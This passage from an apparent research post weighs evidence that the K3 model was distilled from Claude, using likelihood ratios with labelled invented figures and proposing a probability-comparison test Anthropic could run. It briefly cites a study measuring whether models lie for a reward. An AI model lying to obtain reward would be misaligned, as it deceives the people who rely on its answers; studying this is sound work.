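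**K3 may have learned from Claude's text on the public web.** People post Claude's answers, publish articles written with its help and share collections of its outputs as training data. A model trained from scratch in 2026 would take in much more of this text than one trained a year earlier, which could explain why K3 differs from the K2 models. However, the web presumably contains even more text by ChatGPT, so we might expect a model that learned this way to sound more like ChatGPT. A developer who selected only the best-written text could still have ended up with a lot of Claude's.

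**Different developers' models may be growing more alike.** Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found this, and it explains some of the similarities between K3 and Claude. In the MATS study, K3 almost never lied for a reward, but neither did Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2. K3's answers to personality questionnaires matched Sonnet's on seven of eight measures, but an earlier GLM model's matched almost as well. These similarities probably come from training any assistant to be honest and helpful.

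General convergence explains the long texts poorly, though. The same detectors rarely confused Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models with each other, so those models still have recognisable styles. Convergence would make K3 sound like all of them, so it doesn't explain why K3 sounds like Claude in particular.

The combined evidence makes it likely that K3 learned from a substantial amount of text written by Claude. The evidence that Moonshot collected that text itself is much weaker, and the evidence that any of it came from Fable is weaker still.

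### The missing rate

How much should K3's style change our opinion? The likelihood ratio compares how often a sign appears in models that someone distilled from Claude with how often it appears in models that nobody did:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if distilled) / P(sign, if not distilled)

The odds of distillation after seeing the sign equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. The sign here is that good detectors attribute most of a model's texts to Claude and find Claude's traits in them. A model counts as distilled if its developer deliberately collected Claude's answers and trained on them, but not if it learned only from ordinary web pages.

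The numbers below are invented. Suppose the sign appears in 60% of distilled models. Before seeing it, one reader gives distillation a 50% chance and another gives it 20%.

| Sign's rate in models not distilled | Likelihood ratio | First reader: 50% becomes | Second reader: 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 97% | 88% |
| 20% | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |

In the first row, both readers should end up fairly sure that Moonshot distilled Claude, but in the last row the same evidence should hardly change either reader's view. K3's texts are the same in every row, and only the behaviour of other models differs.

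Nobody has measured how often a model that wasn't distilled from Claude calls itself Claude in four answers out of ten. The detectors' mistakes can't be used to estimate this, because some of the models they mistook for Claude may have been distilled from it. The survey of 102 models has the same problem. It also counted any wrong name in reply to any prompt, so it shows only that confusion about names is common.

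K3's use of Claude's name doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that 30% of distilled models call themselves Claude and only 10% of other models do, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying this by the 3 in the middle row to get 9 could count the same evidence twice. Perhaps only models that write like Claude use its name, and half of them do so whether or not they were distilled. That would produce the same 30% and 10%, but among models with Claude's style, the name would be equally common in both groups, so the combined ratio would still be 3.

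Measuring the rate would require models trained on a typical mixture of web pages from 2026, whose developers can show that they didn't collect Claude's answers. Ten such models would not be enough, because even if none of them wrote like Claude, the true rate could still be as high as 26% and the likelihood ratio as low as 2.3. If none of 100 models wrote like Claude, the rate would be at most about 3% and the ratio at least 20.

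### A test that Anthropic could run

Unlike outside researchers, Anthropic has the exact answers it sent to the accounts it linked to Moonshot. K3's weights are open, so Anthropic can also calculate the probability K3 assigns to any text. It could compare K3's probabilities for those answers with its probabilities for new answers that the same Claude model writes to similar prompts and that never leave the company.

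If K3 had learned Claude's style from the web, it should assign about the same probability to both sets of answers. If Moonshot had trained K3 on the answers it collected, K3 should assign those a slightly higher probability than the new ones. The difference for a single answer would be tiny, but Anthropic counted more than 3.4 million exchanges.

The two sets would have to match closely in topic, length and date. A mismatch probably caused the false accusation in Szyller and colleagues' experiment. An outside auditor could reduce the risk of a false accusation by running the same test on models released before the exchanges took place, which should show no difference between the sets.
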